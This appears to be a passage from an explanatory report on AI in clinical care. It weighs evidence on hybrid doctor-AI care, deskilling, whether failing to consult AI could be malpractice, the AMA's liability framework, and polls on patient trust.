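The doctor also doesn't need to review every decision. Suppose the 99% accurate AI flags 50 of its 1,000 decisions as uncertain, and these include five of its ten errors. A doctor who reviews only those 50 fixes two errors and introduces about one, leaving about nine, compared with 26 if the doctor reviews all 1,000. This works only if the AI's errors are concentrated in the decisions it flags. Everett and colleagues hope that future systems will report their confidence accurately enough for doctors to use.

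### Evidence from screening programs and clinics

The largest trial of hybrid care is in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women in Sweden. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

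Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, radiologists in the AI group had 44% fewer readings to do.

This is strong evidence from real patients that hybrid care can beat doctors alone. It doesn't contradict the *JAMA* essay, because the trial had no AI-alone group and the essay had already made an exception for radiology. The AI was an image-reading program, not an LLM. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, considers medical imaging to be AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, partly because randomized trials have tested it. LLMs have much less evidence from randomized trials.

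A randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics found that LLM advice improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure, the main outcome. Ranji, a physician, cites the trial in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, his reply to the essay. He compares the result with decades of efforts to improve hospital quality, which often improved a measure without making patients healthier. He wants studies of patients' outcomes and experience, safety and unintended harms before anyone replaces clinicians with AI.

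The Kenyan trial is a good reason not to assume that better decisions on paper lead to better health. It is weaker evidence against AI working alone, because clinicians made the final decisions. The AI's advice may have made no difference to patients, or it might have helped if clinicians had followed it more often. Many primary care illnesses also get better whatever the doctor does, which makes an effect hard to detect.

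Emanuel and Baker-Butler prefer Zeltzer and colleagues' study of 461 real patient visits, which they describe in a reply that Wachter published on his blog in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). An AI questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment, then physicians saw the patients and made their own recommendations. The physicians' recommendations were worse, even though the physicians had access to the AI's. The study is closer to practice than a test on written cases, because the AI had to get its information from the patients.

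Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* lists several limitations of the study. The visits took place at a virtual urgent care service and mostly concerned simple respiratory and urinary complaints. The experts who judged the recommendations knew which ones came from the AI. In 21% of cases, the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation, so a doctor would still have had to treat about one patient in five. The physicians had access to the AI's advice but may not always have read it, and any visits in which they ignored it were closer to doctor-only care than to hybrid care.

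### Deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of a skill from relying on a tool to do the work. The *JAMA* essay uses it to support the third premise, that the gap between AI and doctors will widen. Medical Economics reports that researchers have already documented deskilling among endoscopists after they used AI to assist with colonoscopies.

Neither the Stanford trial nor the earlier one could detect this, because each doctor took part for only a short time. A hospital's doctors might improve in the month it introduces AI but catch fewer of the AI's errors five years later. In the calculation above, *c* would fall from 40% to perhaps 20%. With an AI that is 90% accurate, the doctor would then fix 20 errors and introduce 18, so the review would hardly be worth the time.

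But deskilling is an awkward argument for AI-alone care. Doctors who lose skills when AI helps them with a task will presumably lose more if they stop doing it altogether. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will still need skilled doctors who don't rely solely on AI, in case a power outage or cyberattack takes hospital computers offline. Those doctors would need regular practice at diagnosing without AI, and the patients they practiced on would get inferior care, by the essay's account. Simulated cases could provide some of this practice.

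The evidence on endoscopists also concerns a visual skill. Doctors who use an LLM to diagnose might similarly lose their ability to reason through a case, or they might learn from its explanations. Everett and colleagues cite deskilling as a concern, but their trial did not measure it.

### The physicians' replies and the authors' answers

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments and that some contradicted the authors' conclusions, according to 凤凰网. He also mentioned a February study, apparently the Oxford one, in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. Emanuel replied that he and his coauthors were predicting what AI would be like in four years. That answers the complaint that AI isn't good enough yet, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about how patients fare.

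Whyte also questioned whether the five tasks amount to medicine, telling Owens that he doesn't consider just carrying out a diagnostic test to be practicing medicine. He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Many people would not, at least today, but their preference doesn't show which kind of care is more accurate. Chest pain also suits Whyte's argument better than adjusting a blood pressure drug would, because a patient with chest pain needs an examination, a heart tracing and possibly an urgent procedure.

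Wachter's view is closer to the authors', although they wrote the essay partly to argue against his book *A Giant Leap*, in which he ranks doctors with AI as the highest tier of care and AI alone as medicine's "economy class." He agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when it has "a curated set of facts," and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He also expects AI to learn to pick out the important facts from a messy case. He disagrees with the authors about what follows from this, because he thinks doctors do much besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and that patients will continue to value that other work.

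He compares the doctor to a hotel doorman. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may find out too late that he did more than open the door. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping an unnecessary doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. They also cite research suggesting that doctors prescribe inappropriate drugs to 15% to 35% of older people living at home. They compare keeping a doctor involved to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they say would kill 70% more people than using Waymo's driverless cars.

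These figures show that doctors make many mistakes, but not that AI alone would make fewer with the same patients. Waymo can count the crashes of its driverless cars, but no one has comparable numbers for care by AI alone. Emanuel himself says that researchers need better data on how often doctors misdiagnose people. He blames the shortage of real-world tests partly on unsettled rules about approval, liability and payment.

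Emanuel and Baker-Butler also reject the Oxford study, which Wachter had cited as evidence that patients don't know which facts matter. They point out that its participants were describing someone else's symptoms. One scenario involved the worst headache of the patient's life, which a participant reported as a bad headache. They argue that someone in that much pain would have told the AI so.

That is a fair criticism of the study, but it also applies to an experiment they cite themselves, in which expert physicians rated Google's AMIE favorably for drawing out patients' complaints in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for doctors. The patients were actors. AMIE asked better questions than the doctors did, but the actors answered from a script, and a real patient may not know the answer.

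Prasad thinks it entirely plausible that doctors will override AI and make outcomes worse. He also doubts that the need for human contact protects doctors' jobs as they are now. He estimates that an oncologist spends perhaps 5% of the week on long end-of-life conversations, which a nurse or a palliative care doctor could often have instead. If he is right, AI could make the medical decisions and patients could still keep much of what Wachter values, as long as someone examined them and noticed when the AI's facts were wrong.

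## Whether it is malpractice not to consult AI

US doctors do not commit malpractice merely by diagnosing or prescribing without consulting AI. Felipe Millon of OpenAI claimed otherwise at the summit, and Kennedy attributed much the same view to Sam Altman. Founded reports that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and former OpenAI board member, had already said in April 2026 that a doctor who doesn't use a leading model for second opinions is "bordering on committing malpractice."

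Remarks like these can describe the law today, predict what it will become, or recommend a change. Each of those claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Skipping AI is malpractice now | A ruling or statute to that effect, or proof that competent doctors routinely consult AI in such cases |
| It will become malpractice | Signs that doctors, hospitals and specialty societies are making AI second opinions routine |
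| It ought to be malpractice | Proof that a legal duty to consult AI would leave patients better off, after counting its costs and errors |

### The four elements of malpractice

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to prove four things:

- Duty: the doctor had accepted the person as a patient and so owed them competent care.
- Breach: the care fell below the standard of care, meaning the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent physician in the circumstances.
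- Causation: with proper care, the patient would more likely than not have avoided the injury.
- Damage: the patient suffered a harm for which a court can award money.

Millon's claim leaves out causation and damage. If a doctor does not consult AI and the patient is not harmed, there is no malpractice, however careless the doctor was.

The earlier example of the man with a forgotten penicillin allergy shows how hard the other elements can be to prove. Suppose his doctor finds nothing on the allergy list, asks him about allergies and prescribes penicillin, and he has a severe reaction. Duty and damage are clear. To prove causation, his lawyer must show that an AI would have found the letter on page 640 and that the doctor would have acted on it. The lawyer could run the record through a model now, but the developer may have replaced the version available at the time. To prove breach, the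 lawyer must show that a competent doctor would have had AI search the file. A doctor who checked the list and asked the patient has probably met today's standard.

If a competent doctor would have caught the problem without AI, the patient can sue over the mistake and doesn't need to argue that the doctor should have consulted AI. A duty to consult AI would matter most when AI would catch something that competent doctors would miss, and current law usually protects the doctor in those cases.

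### How courts set the standard of care

Judges and jurors rarely know enough medicine to decide for themselves what a doctor should have done, so each side normally calls physicians as expert witnesses to testify about what competent colleagues do. Many states treat this professional custom as nearly decisive. Others let the jury decide what a reasonable physician would have done, with custom as strong evidence.

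Most physicians now use AI at work, but mainly for paperwork, so their use does not establish a custom of getting second opinions from it. Even if most doctors did consult AI about diagnoses, the rest would not automatically be negligent, because many courts accept a less common approach if a respectable minority of competent physicians follows it.

Customary medical practice may be losing some of its weight in malpractice cases. In May 2024, the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and legal scholars, approved a new restatement of malpractice law that gives courts more room to look beyond what doctors customarily do. Restatements influence courts but don't bind them, so each state's courts decide whether to adopt this one.

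### When a whole profession's custom is too low

The best-known precedent for overriding custom is a 1932 federal appeals court ruling about tugboats. In 1928, two tugs, including the T.J. Hooper, lost the barges they were towing in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court still held these owners responsible. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices," and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

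Washington State's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to doctors in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen her ophthalmologists for years before they tested her for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, often because of high pressure in the eye. By then she was 32 and had lost much of her vision. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court ruled that the doctors were negligent even though they had followed this custom, because the pressure test was simple, cheap and harmless.

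A lawyer could make the same argument about AI, which is also cheap and widely available. But a pressure test gives a measurement that a doctor can check by repeating it, while an LLM's second opinion is a judgment that may be wrong. If that opinion contradicts a correct diagnosis, the patient may get an unnecessary biopsy or the wrong drug. The lawyer would have to persuade a court that consulting AI prevents more harm than it causes.

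*Helling* is also a weak precedent. Few courts elsewhere followed it, and Washington's legislature passed a law the next year to restore the standard of care set by the profession. The state's supreme court later held that the law had not fully done so. The two cases show that a court can find a custom negligent, but a doctor who follows an accepted custom today has little reason to expect such a ruling.

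### Lawsuits, laws and insurers' advice so far

Insurers would probably be among the first to notice if patients began winning suits over doctors' failure to consult AI. In October 2025, Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, the country's largest physician-owned malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that no documented US malpractice case had AI at its center. The company's chief executive, Richard Anderson, had still seen almost no AI-related suits by the following June, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). The insurer's *Will Courts Hold Physicians Accountable for AI Decisions?* says early cases suggest courts will keep relying on traditional malpractice principles.

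The shortage of cases is weak evidence about what courts will do, since malpractice suits take years and most settle before a judge rules. But it counts against the claim that the law has already changed. Srivastava also warned that not using AI "could be seen as negligent," and that relying on it too heavily may be careless. Her claim, that doctors should prepare for a risk, is much more cautious than Millon's.

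State laws have tended to regulate doctors' use of AI rather than require it. For example, a Texas law that took effect in September 2025 allows but does not require practitioners to use AI for diagnosis. Those who do must review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it.

### Why following unusual advice is risky

Anderson thinks malpractice law currently discourages doctors from following AI's advice when it differs from the standard of care. If a doctor follows such advice and the patient does badly, then "by definition, the doctor has violated the standard of care," he said in a podcast that Littrell quotes. If the patient does well, there is no damage and therefore no suit, but the doctor gets no legal reward either.

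An analysis in *JAMA* by the law professor Nicholson Price and colleagues reaches similar conclusions. As HealthExec's *How to avoid malpractice suits stemming from AI utilization—or lack thereof* summarizes it, when a patient is harmed, doctors are more likely to be sued if they rejected AI's advice to follow established guidelines or accepted its advice to depart from them. Dai and Singh (2021), who model how liability affects doctors' choices, take an example from that analysis. In it, the standard dose of bevacizumab, an ovarian cancer drug, is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every three weeks, but a few patients might do better on 75. An AI could recommend either dose, and the doctor could follow or reject the advice.

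| AI's advice | Doctor's choice | Outcome | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Follows it | Good | No, because there is no injury |
| Standard dose | Follows it | Bad | No, because the care met the standard |
| Standard dose | Rejects it and gives the higher dose | Good | No, because there is no injury |
| Standard dose | Rejects it and gives the higher dose | Bad | **Yes** |
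| Higher dose | Follows it | Good | No, because there is no injury |
| Higher dose | Follows it | Bad | **Yes** |
| Higher dose | Rejects it and gives the standard dose | Good | No, because there is no injury |
| Higher dose | Rejects it and gives the standard dose | Bad | Probably not, though the patient's lawyer could point to the AI's advice |

The two cases marked "yes" assume that the higher dose caused the injury. In both, the doctor departed from standard care and the patient had a bad outcome. The AI's recommendation makes no difference, so under current law a doctor who gives the standard dose without consulting AI is generally safe from liability too.

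This can push doctors toward worse care. Suppose that for 100 similar patients, the standard treatment would injure 20 and the AI's unusual recommendation would injure 10. A doctor who follows the AI prevents 10 injuries but could be sued over the 10 that still occur, while a doctor who gives everyone the standard treatment leaves 20 patients injured and, in principle, is liable to none of them.

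Anderson's "by definition" goes too far, because the standard of care is often a range of acceptable treatments. A doctor can have a defense for an unusual choice if good evidence supports it and the patient agrees after the doctor explains it. Price and colleagues expect that relying on AI will become a defense for doctors who depart from the standard. That would reduce the risk of using AI without requiring doctors to use it.

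### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

The table describes how the law should work, but juries may decide differently. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read about a patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice to provide either standard or nonstandard care.

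When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than doctors who rejected it, in line with the table. When it had recommended nonstandard care, participants did not judge doctors more favorably for rejecting the advice and providing standard care. Jurors may therefore be more forgiving of doctors who follow unusual AI advice than Anderson fears, and less forgiving of those who ignore it.

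In a later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 people to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They varied what they told participants about AI.

| What participants learned | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
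|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI had also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| AI had found the problem | 73% | 79% |

Participants were clearly more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had overruled an AI warning. They were not significantly less likely to do so when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist. A doctor worried only about lawsuits might conclude that it is safer not to consult AI, since there would then be no ignored warning to show a jury. But the effect of an ignored warning depends partly on what the defense tells the jury. In the brain bleed case, the share siding with the patient fell to 49% when participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

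Neither experiment tested Millon's claim, because no participant judged a doctor accused of failing to consult an available AI. The participants also read short descriptions on their own, while real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive a judge's instructions and deliberate together.

### Whether skipping AI will become malpractice, and whether it should

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue that once AI is demonstrably better at diagnosis than doctors, existing malpractice law will require doctors to use it. On this view, expert witnesses would begin to testify that competent doctors consult AI, and a court impatient with slow adopters could cite *The T.J. Hooper*.

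Anderson also expects AI to become the standard of care eventually, but in a "piecemeal" way that varies by place and system. That seems more likely than a general duty to consult AI, because a court would have to say which AI a doctor should have used and for what. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has validated more than 1,000 AI tools, according to Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026), and many more are in use. Using AI to search long records may become a duty sooner than using it for diagnosis. Doctors already use AI record summaries heavily, the software is often built into the hospital's system, and a doctor can quickly check a letter the AI finds.

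Froomkin and colleagues also warn that a duty to use AI could, if courts or hospitals handled it badly, undermine the safety that malpractice law exists to protect. Doctors afraid of a lawsuit might defer to AI even when they had good reason to think it was wrong, and then lose the skill to notice its errors.

The American Bazaar's *The malpractice question with AI is not what the doctor did* reads Hoffman's remark as a comment on changing expectations rather than a legal claim. The article argues that new medical technology usually has to improve care before doctors adopt it, and becomes standard practice only after that, but that doctors are now expected to use AI before there is evidence that it improves care.

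The formula Judge Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) helps show what evidence is missing. Under it, a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose consulting AI costs $60 per patient, with $15 for the doctor's time and an average of $45 for tests and treatment prompted by false alarms. If it prevents one $500,000 injury for every 5,000 patients, the expected benefit is $100 per patient and the doctor should consult it. If it prevents one for every 10,000, the benefit is $50 and consulting it isn't worth the cost.

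These numbers are invented, and nobody has good data to replace them. AI's high scores on written cases suggest that it could prevent some injuries but don't show how many. The answer will also differ by task. A duty to have AI check a long record for drug allergies would be much easier to justify than a duty to consult it about every sore throat.

### The AMA's framework for AI liability

On October 29, 2026, a month after Kennedy's speech, the AMA published a framework on who should be responsible when AI used in patient care goes wrong (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The framework divides responsibility among physicians, AI developers and the organizations that deploy AI. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the AMA reasons that doctors should not have to shield patients from AI's errors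 when others control much of how it is developed and deployed.

Two weeks later, the AMA called for federal and state legislation along these lines (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It had sought some of this before. An earlier AMA policy, quoted in Nashville Medical News, assigned liability to whoever requires doctors to use AI and to the developers of autonomous systems.

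| Situation | Who would be responsible under the AMA's proposals |
|---|---|
| An AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended | The developer or vendor |
| A hospital, insurer or vendor requires a particular AI product, and it causes a harmful error | The organization that required it |
| An autonomous AI system fails or misdiagnoses a patient | The developer |
| A physician uses a product in a way its developer did not intend | The physician could still be liable |

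The AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Its best argument is that doctors cannot detect some AI errors. For example, an AI might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete lab results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to check what information it used.

The framework also targets indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). In these clauses, one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's legal losses. A hospital that signs one with an AI vendor may end up paying for the vendor's mistakes, even if a court holds the vendor responsible.

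Developers can reply that they never see the patient and do not make the final decision. Bettelheim reports that this defense worked in an Alabama wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, where the software developer was not liable because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. Device makers also object to some of the oversight that would come with more responsibility. Their trade group, AdvaMed, has asked the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, because flaws in opaque systems are hard for anyone else to find.

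Protecting doctors from liability could leave injured patients with nobody they can successfully sue. Glenn Cohen, the Harvard bioethics expert, told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to learn how an AI product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the product caused their injury. The parties may also blame one another. If a state protected the doctor but let the developer keep the defense that succeeded in Alabama, a patient could lose against both. The AMA's proposals avoid this only if legislators make developers liable at the same time as they protect physicians.

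A shield could also give doctors less reason to check what AI recommends. The AMA and the other groups said in their joint statement that physicians "take responsibility for the care they provide." Protecting doctors from errors they could not have detected is consistent with that, but protecting them whenever they used the product as intended is harder to reconcile with it, because an attentive doctor could have caught some of the errors it would cover.

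General chatbots fit the framework poorly because it isn't clear what counts as using one as intended. In August 2026, MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him—now he’s suing OpenAI* reported on a suit by Scott Winters, whose lawyer said that ChatGPT would be guilty of malpractice if it were a physician. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that ChatGPT "should never be used as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis, or treatment." That statement doesn't rule out recommending ChatGPT for second opinions. But if courts accepted Millon's view, doctors would have a legal duty to consult products like OpenAI's, and OpenAI could still argue that a doctor who acted on a wrong answer was responsible.

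## The physician groups' argument about expertise, trust and responsibility

The American Medical Association (AMA) and the five specialty societies based their reply to Kennedy on what physicians do and on the harm that careless praise of AI might cause, rather than on test scores. Their joint statement makes five main claims, and evidence can settle some of them better than others.

| Claim | Kind of claim |
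|---|---|
| Physicians judge each patient in context | Factual, because researchers can check how often they do it |
| Physicians take responsibility for the care they provide | Partly factual and partly a professional promise |
| Calling AI inherently better informed diminishes physicians' expertise | Factual if it means that people value doctors' knowledge less, but a value judgment if it means disrespect |
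| Such talk may undermine patients' trust | A prediction about patients |
| Setting physicians against technology does not help people use it safely | A prediction, combined with advice about how to talk |

The groups concluded that people should not talk about AI in this way. That conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the trust at risk is worth keeping. Trusting a doctor helps patients when the doctor is right but can harm them when the doctor is wrong, so a remark that makes patients more skeptical could help some and hurt others.

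### Whether physicians judge patients in context

Doctors can examine patients, which chatbots can't do, but the groups also meant that doctors take account of a patient's needs and circumstances. Researchers have tested how reliably they do this. For a study published in 2010, Saul Weiner, Alan Schwartz and colleagues sent actors posing as patients to 111 internists, who did not know which visits were fake. The doctors planned appropriate care in 73% of visits when the case was straightforward, but in only 22% when the right plan depended on something in the patient's life. For example, a man whose asthma was getting worse mentioned that he had lost his job. He needed a cheaper inhaler, not a stronger one, but a doctor would learn this only by asking about the remark.

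The groups' claim therefore describes good practice better than typical practice. Doctors can find out things that are not in the record, but they often fail to. The study doesn't show that AI would do better, because it didn't test AI with those patients. But a chatbot can also ask about a lost job, and it has more time to do so.

### Whether a true claim can diminish expertise

A remark about AI can make doctors' skill seem less valuable without making any doctor less skilled, and a true remark can do this as easily as a false one. Satellite navigation, for example, made it less useful for London taxi drivers to have memorized thousands of streets. Saying so diminished the drivers' expertise in one sense, although they still knew the streets and the remark was true.

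The groups' better objection is that Kennedy's claim is false as a general statement, because an AI that has only the patient's record can lack what a doctor learns from an examination. This objection does not depend on how the claim affects doctors' standing.

It also does not apply to narrower claims. In most tests on written cases, recent models' diagnoses are correct more often than doctors'. Patients and hospitals need to know this, even if saying so may lower the prestige of a skill that doctors spend years acquiring.

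The groups also objected to the suggestion that doctors can't be trusted to decide without consulting AI first. Felipe Millon of OpenAI called it malpractice not to consult it, which accuses most doctors of negligence, and the groups had good reason to object to that. A duty to check isn't necessarily an insult, since airlines require pilots to use checklists and few passengers conclude that pilots are incompetent.

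### Whether praise of AI lowers trust in doctors

Most pollsters have asked how patients feel about AI, not whether hearing it praised changes how they feel about doctors.

In a Gallup poll published in November 2026, over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment, but only if a clinician could review and override them. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports that patients' comfort with such tools is growing. Only 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, about 20 points below the share of patients who said they were, according to Yesil (2026), in *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*. Doctors may also misjudge how patients will react to praise of AI, which is a reason for caution about the groups' prediction.

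Other polls look less favorable to AI. In a June Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, the news site FingerLakes1 reports in *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026). In an Ohio State University poll covered in HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care*, 42% were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024.

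| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, published November 2026 | AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that a clinician can override | Over half comfortable |
| Pew, June 2026 | A provider relying on AI for diagnosis and treatment | 30% comfortable, 60% uncomfortable |
| Ohio State, published April 2026 | AI as part of one's care | 42% open to it |
| West Health and Gallup, late 2025 | Accuracy of AI health information, among people who had used it | 4% strongly trust it |

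Wording probably explains much of the difference between Gallup and Pew. Gallup asked about AI with a clinician who could overrule it, while Pew asked about a doctor who "relies on" AI, which may sound like a doctor who has stopped thinking. The results support the groups' view that patients want a doctor involved. They do not show that patients are safer with one, because people can feel reassured by a check even when it adds errors.

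Americans still turn to doctors much more than to chatbots for health information. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* reports that in an October 2025 Pew survey, 85% of respondents got health information from providers at least sometimes, and 22% from AI chatbots. Respondents also rated the quality of providers' information highest. TechTarget reports a similar gap in a Gallup survey, in which nearly three-quarters turned to doctors for medical information and 16% to chatbots.

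They also have more confidence in doctors than in AI companies to handle AI in healthcare, but only 26% had high confidence in doctors in Pew's June survey. Another 34% had some, and 25% had little or none. At least half had little or no confidence in AI companies, insurers or the government. An official who praises AI companies' products may therefore persuade fewer patients than the groups fear.

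Two other findings favor the groups. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents in the same survey expected AI to make relationships between patients and doctors worse, while only 10% expected it to improve them. These were predictions made three months before Kennedy spoke, not reports of trust already lost. Gallup also estimates from its survey with West Health that about 14 million adults, roughly a fifth of those who have used AI for health information, have skipped a visit to a provider after using it. But some of them may have had a cold that needed no visit, and others may have been unable to afford one.

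Researchers could test the groups' prediction by randomly assigning patients to hear Kennedy's remark or an unrelated one, then asking how much they trust their own doctor and whether they would follow the doctor's advice. The remark might have little effect on someone who has seen the same doctor for years. Kennedy's attack on officials who say "Trust the experts" might do more damage than his comparison of doctors with AI, so researchers would need to test the two separately.

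In a related experiment published in 2025, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed more than 1,200 US adults an advertisement for a family doctor, with or without a line mentioning that the doctor used AI. People who saw the line rated the doctor as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic, even when the doctor used AI only for administration. A doctor can therefore lose some trust just by adopting the tools that the six groups welcome.

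This gives doctors a reason to keep quiet about using AI, and patients would dislike not being told. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 72% of respondents said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them when AI is used in their care, and 63% wanted more say over whether it is used. Only 16% said a provider had used AI in their care, while 46% were not sure. If many patients later learn that their doctor consulted AI without telling them, that could hurt trust more than a speech would.

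### What taking responsibility involves

The groups said that physicians take responsibility for the care they provide. This means that a physician explains a decision, answers to the patient for the outcome, and faces a penalty if the decision was careless.

| | Physician | AI system | Company that makes the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Can give reasons, though people sometimes misremember how they decided | Can write out reasons, but they may not match how it produced the answer | Can disclose tests and logs, but often can't say why a model gave a particular answer |
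| Answering to the patient | Can meet the patient, admit an error and change the treatment | Can revise its advice if someone reports a problem | Can employ people to do this, but a chatbot developer rarely knows the patient |
| Facing a penalty | Can lose a lawsuit or a medical license | Has no money or career to lose | Can pay damages and fines, or lose the right to sell the product |

A company could bear much of this responsibility. Courts already hold hospitals, which are also organizations, liable for their employees' mistakes. A large AI developer could also compensate an injured patient more easily than a single doctor. In its own liability proposals, the AMA assumes that developers can be held responsible for some injuries.

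The groups can argue that AI companies mostly don't take responsibility yet, but not that only a physician is able to. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 75% of patients were concerned about unclear accountability if AI contributed to a poor outcome. Wolters Kluwer benefits from this concern because it sells expert-reviewed medical reference tools, but Pew also found that people have little confidence in AI companies.

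An accountable doctor can be less accurate than an AI that nobody answers for. If the doctor would misdiagnose 20 out of 100 patients and the AI would misdiagnose 10, many patients would reasonably choose the AI. But accountability also affects later patients, since a company that has to pay for errors has a reason to find and fix them. This matters more for software than for a single doctor, because one software flaw can affect thousands of patients before anyone notices.

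Doctors also need some control over a decision if they are to be responsible for it in more than name. If a hospital gives a doctor 20 seconds to approve each AI recommendation, a patient can see from the doctor's signature whom to blame, but the signature provides little protection against mistakes.

### The AMA's view of the physician's role

The AMA began using the term "augmented intelligence" in its policy in 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the term was not a response to Kennedy or to chatbots that diagnose. This timing makes the term harder to dismiss as a reaction to new competition, but the AMA also decided that AI should assist doctors before anyone had tested today's models.

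The American College of Physicians recommended in 2024 that AI support clinical decisions rather than make them. This is also a view about what role AI should have. Evidence that AI makes better decisions would weaken the case for the recommendation but not prove it wrong, because the college could still value having a person decide.

In August 2026, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society, a nonprofit that promotes digital health technology, published a framework for physicians' role in the age of AI. Owens reports that they accepted that "individual tasks will evolve" but described physicians' responsibilities as "remarkably stable." These include human connection, clinical judgment, and making sure people use the technology responsibly.

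The AMA can answer part of Emanuel and Khosla's *JAMA* essay by separating tasks from responsibilities. It can accept that AI will take over some of the essay's five cognitive tasks and still say that a physician should oversee the patient's care. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, takes this position. According to Littrell, he told *Wired* that the AMA sees potential in the tools only within a care plan that a physician governs.

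But clinical judgment doesn't clearly belong on the list of stable responsibilities. It includes choosing between diagnoses or drugs, which researchers measure when they compare AI with doctors. If AI becomes reliably better at these choices with real patients, the AMA will need another reason for doctors to make the final decision. Human connection could still be a reason to have a doctor in the room, but not to let that doctor overrule a more accurate diagnosis.

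Whyte told Owens that the practice of medicine is "an art," and eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that he stressed human judgment and intuition. Intuition can be valuable, especially when a doctor senses that a patient is sicker than the measurements indicate. But it can also be wrong, and researchers can count how often, even if medicine is an art.

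The American Medical Association has also issued a press release, with "don't call it doctor" in its headline, that distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. The naming rule is sensible, since a patient who sees the word "doctor" may assume that a licensed person is involved, but it does not show which tasks AI can do safely.

### How doctors use AI

The American Medical Association's (AMA) *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* is the main evidence for the groups' statement that physicians embrace useful technology. The AMA announced that more than 80% of physicians "use AI professionally," but the survey's 81% figure covers "any awareness or use." It combines 72% who used AI for at least one purpose in their practice with 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered.

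The 72% figure is the better measure of use. That share was 38% in 2023 and 48% in 2024, so it nearly doubled in three years. The AMA surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, and 1,342 of them answered this question.

| Use of AI in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
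| Documenting billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summarizing patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translating | 14% | 18% |
| Helping with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Only about one physician in six used AI to help with diagnosis. But the most common use, summarizing medical information, is closer to clinical judgment than it sounds, because a doctor who asks for a summary of the recommended treatments for a disease may get much the same advice as one who describes a patient and asks what to prescribe.

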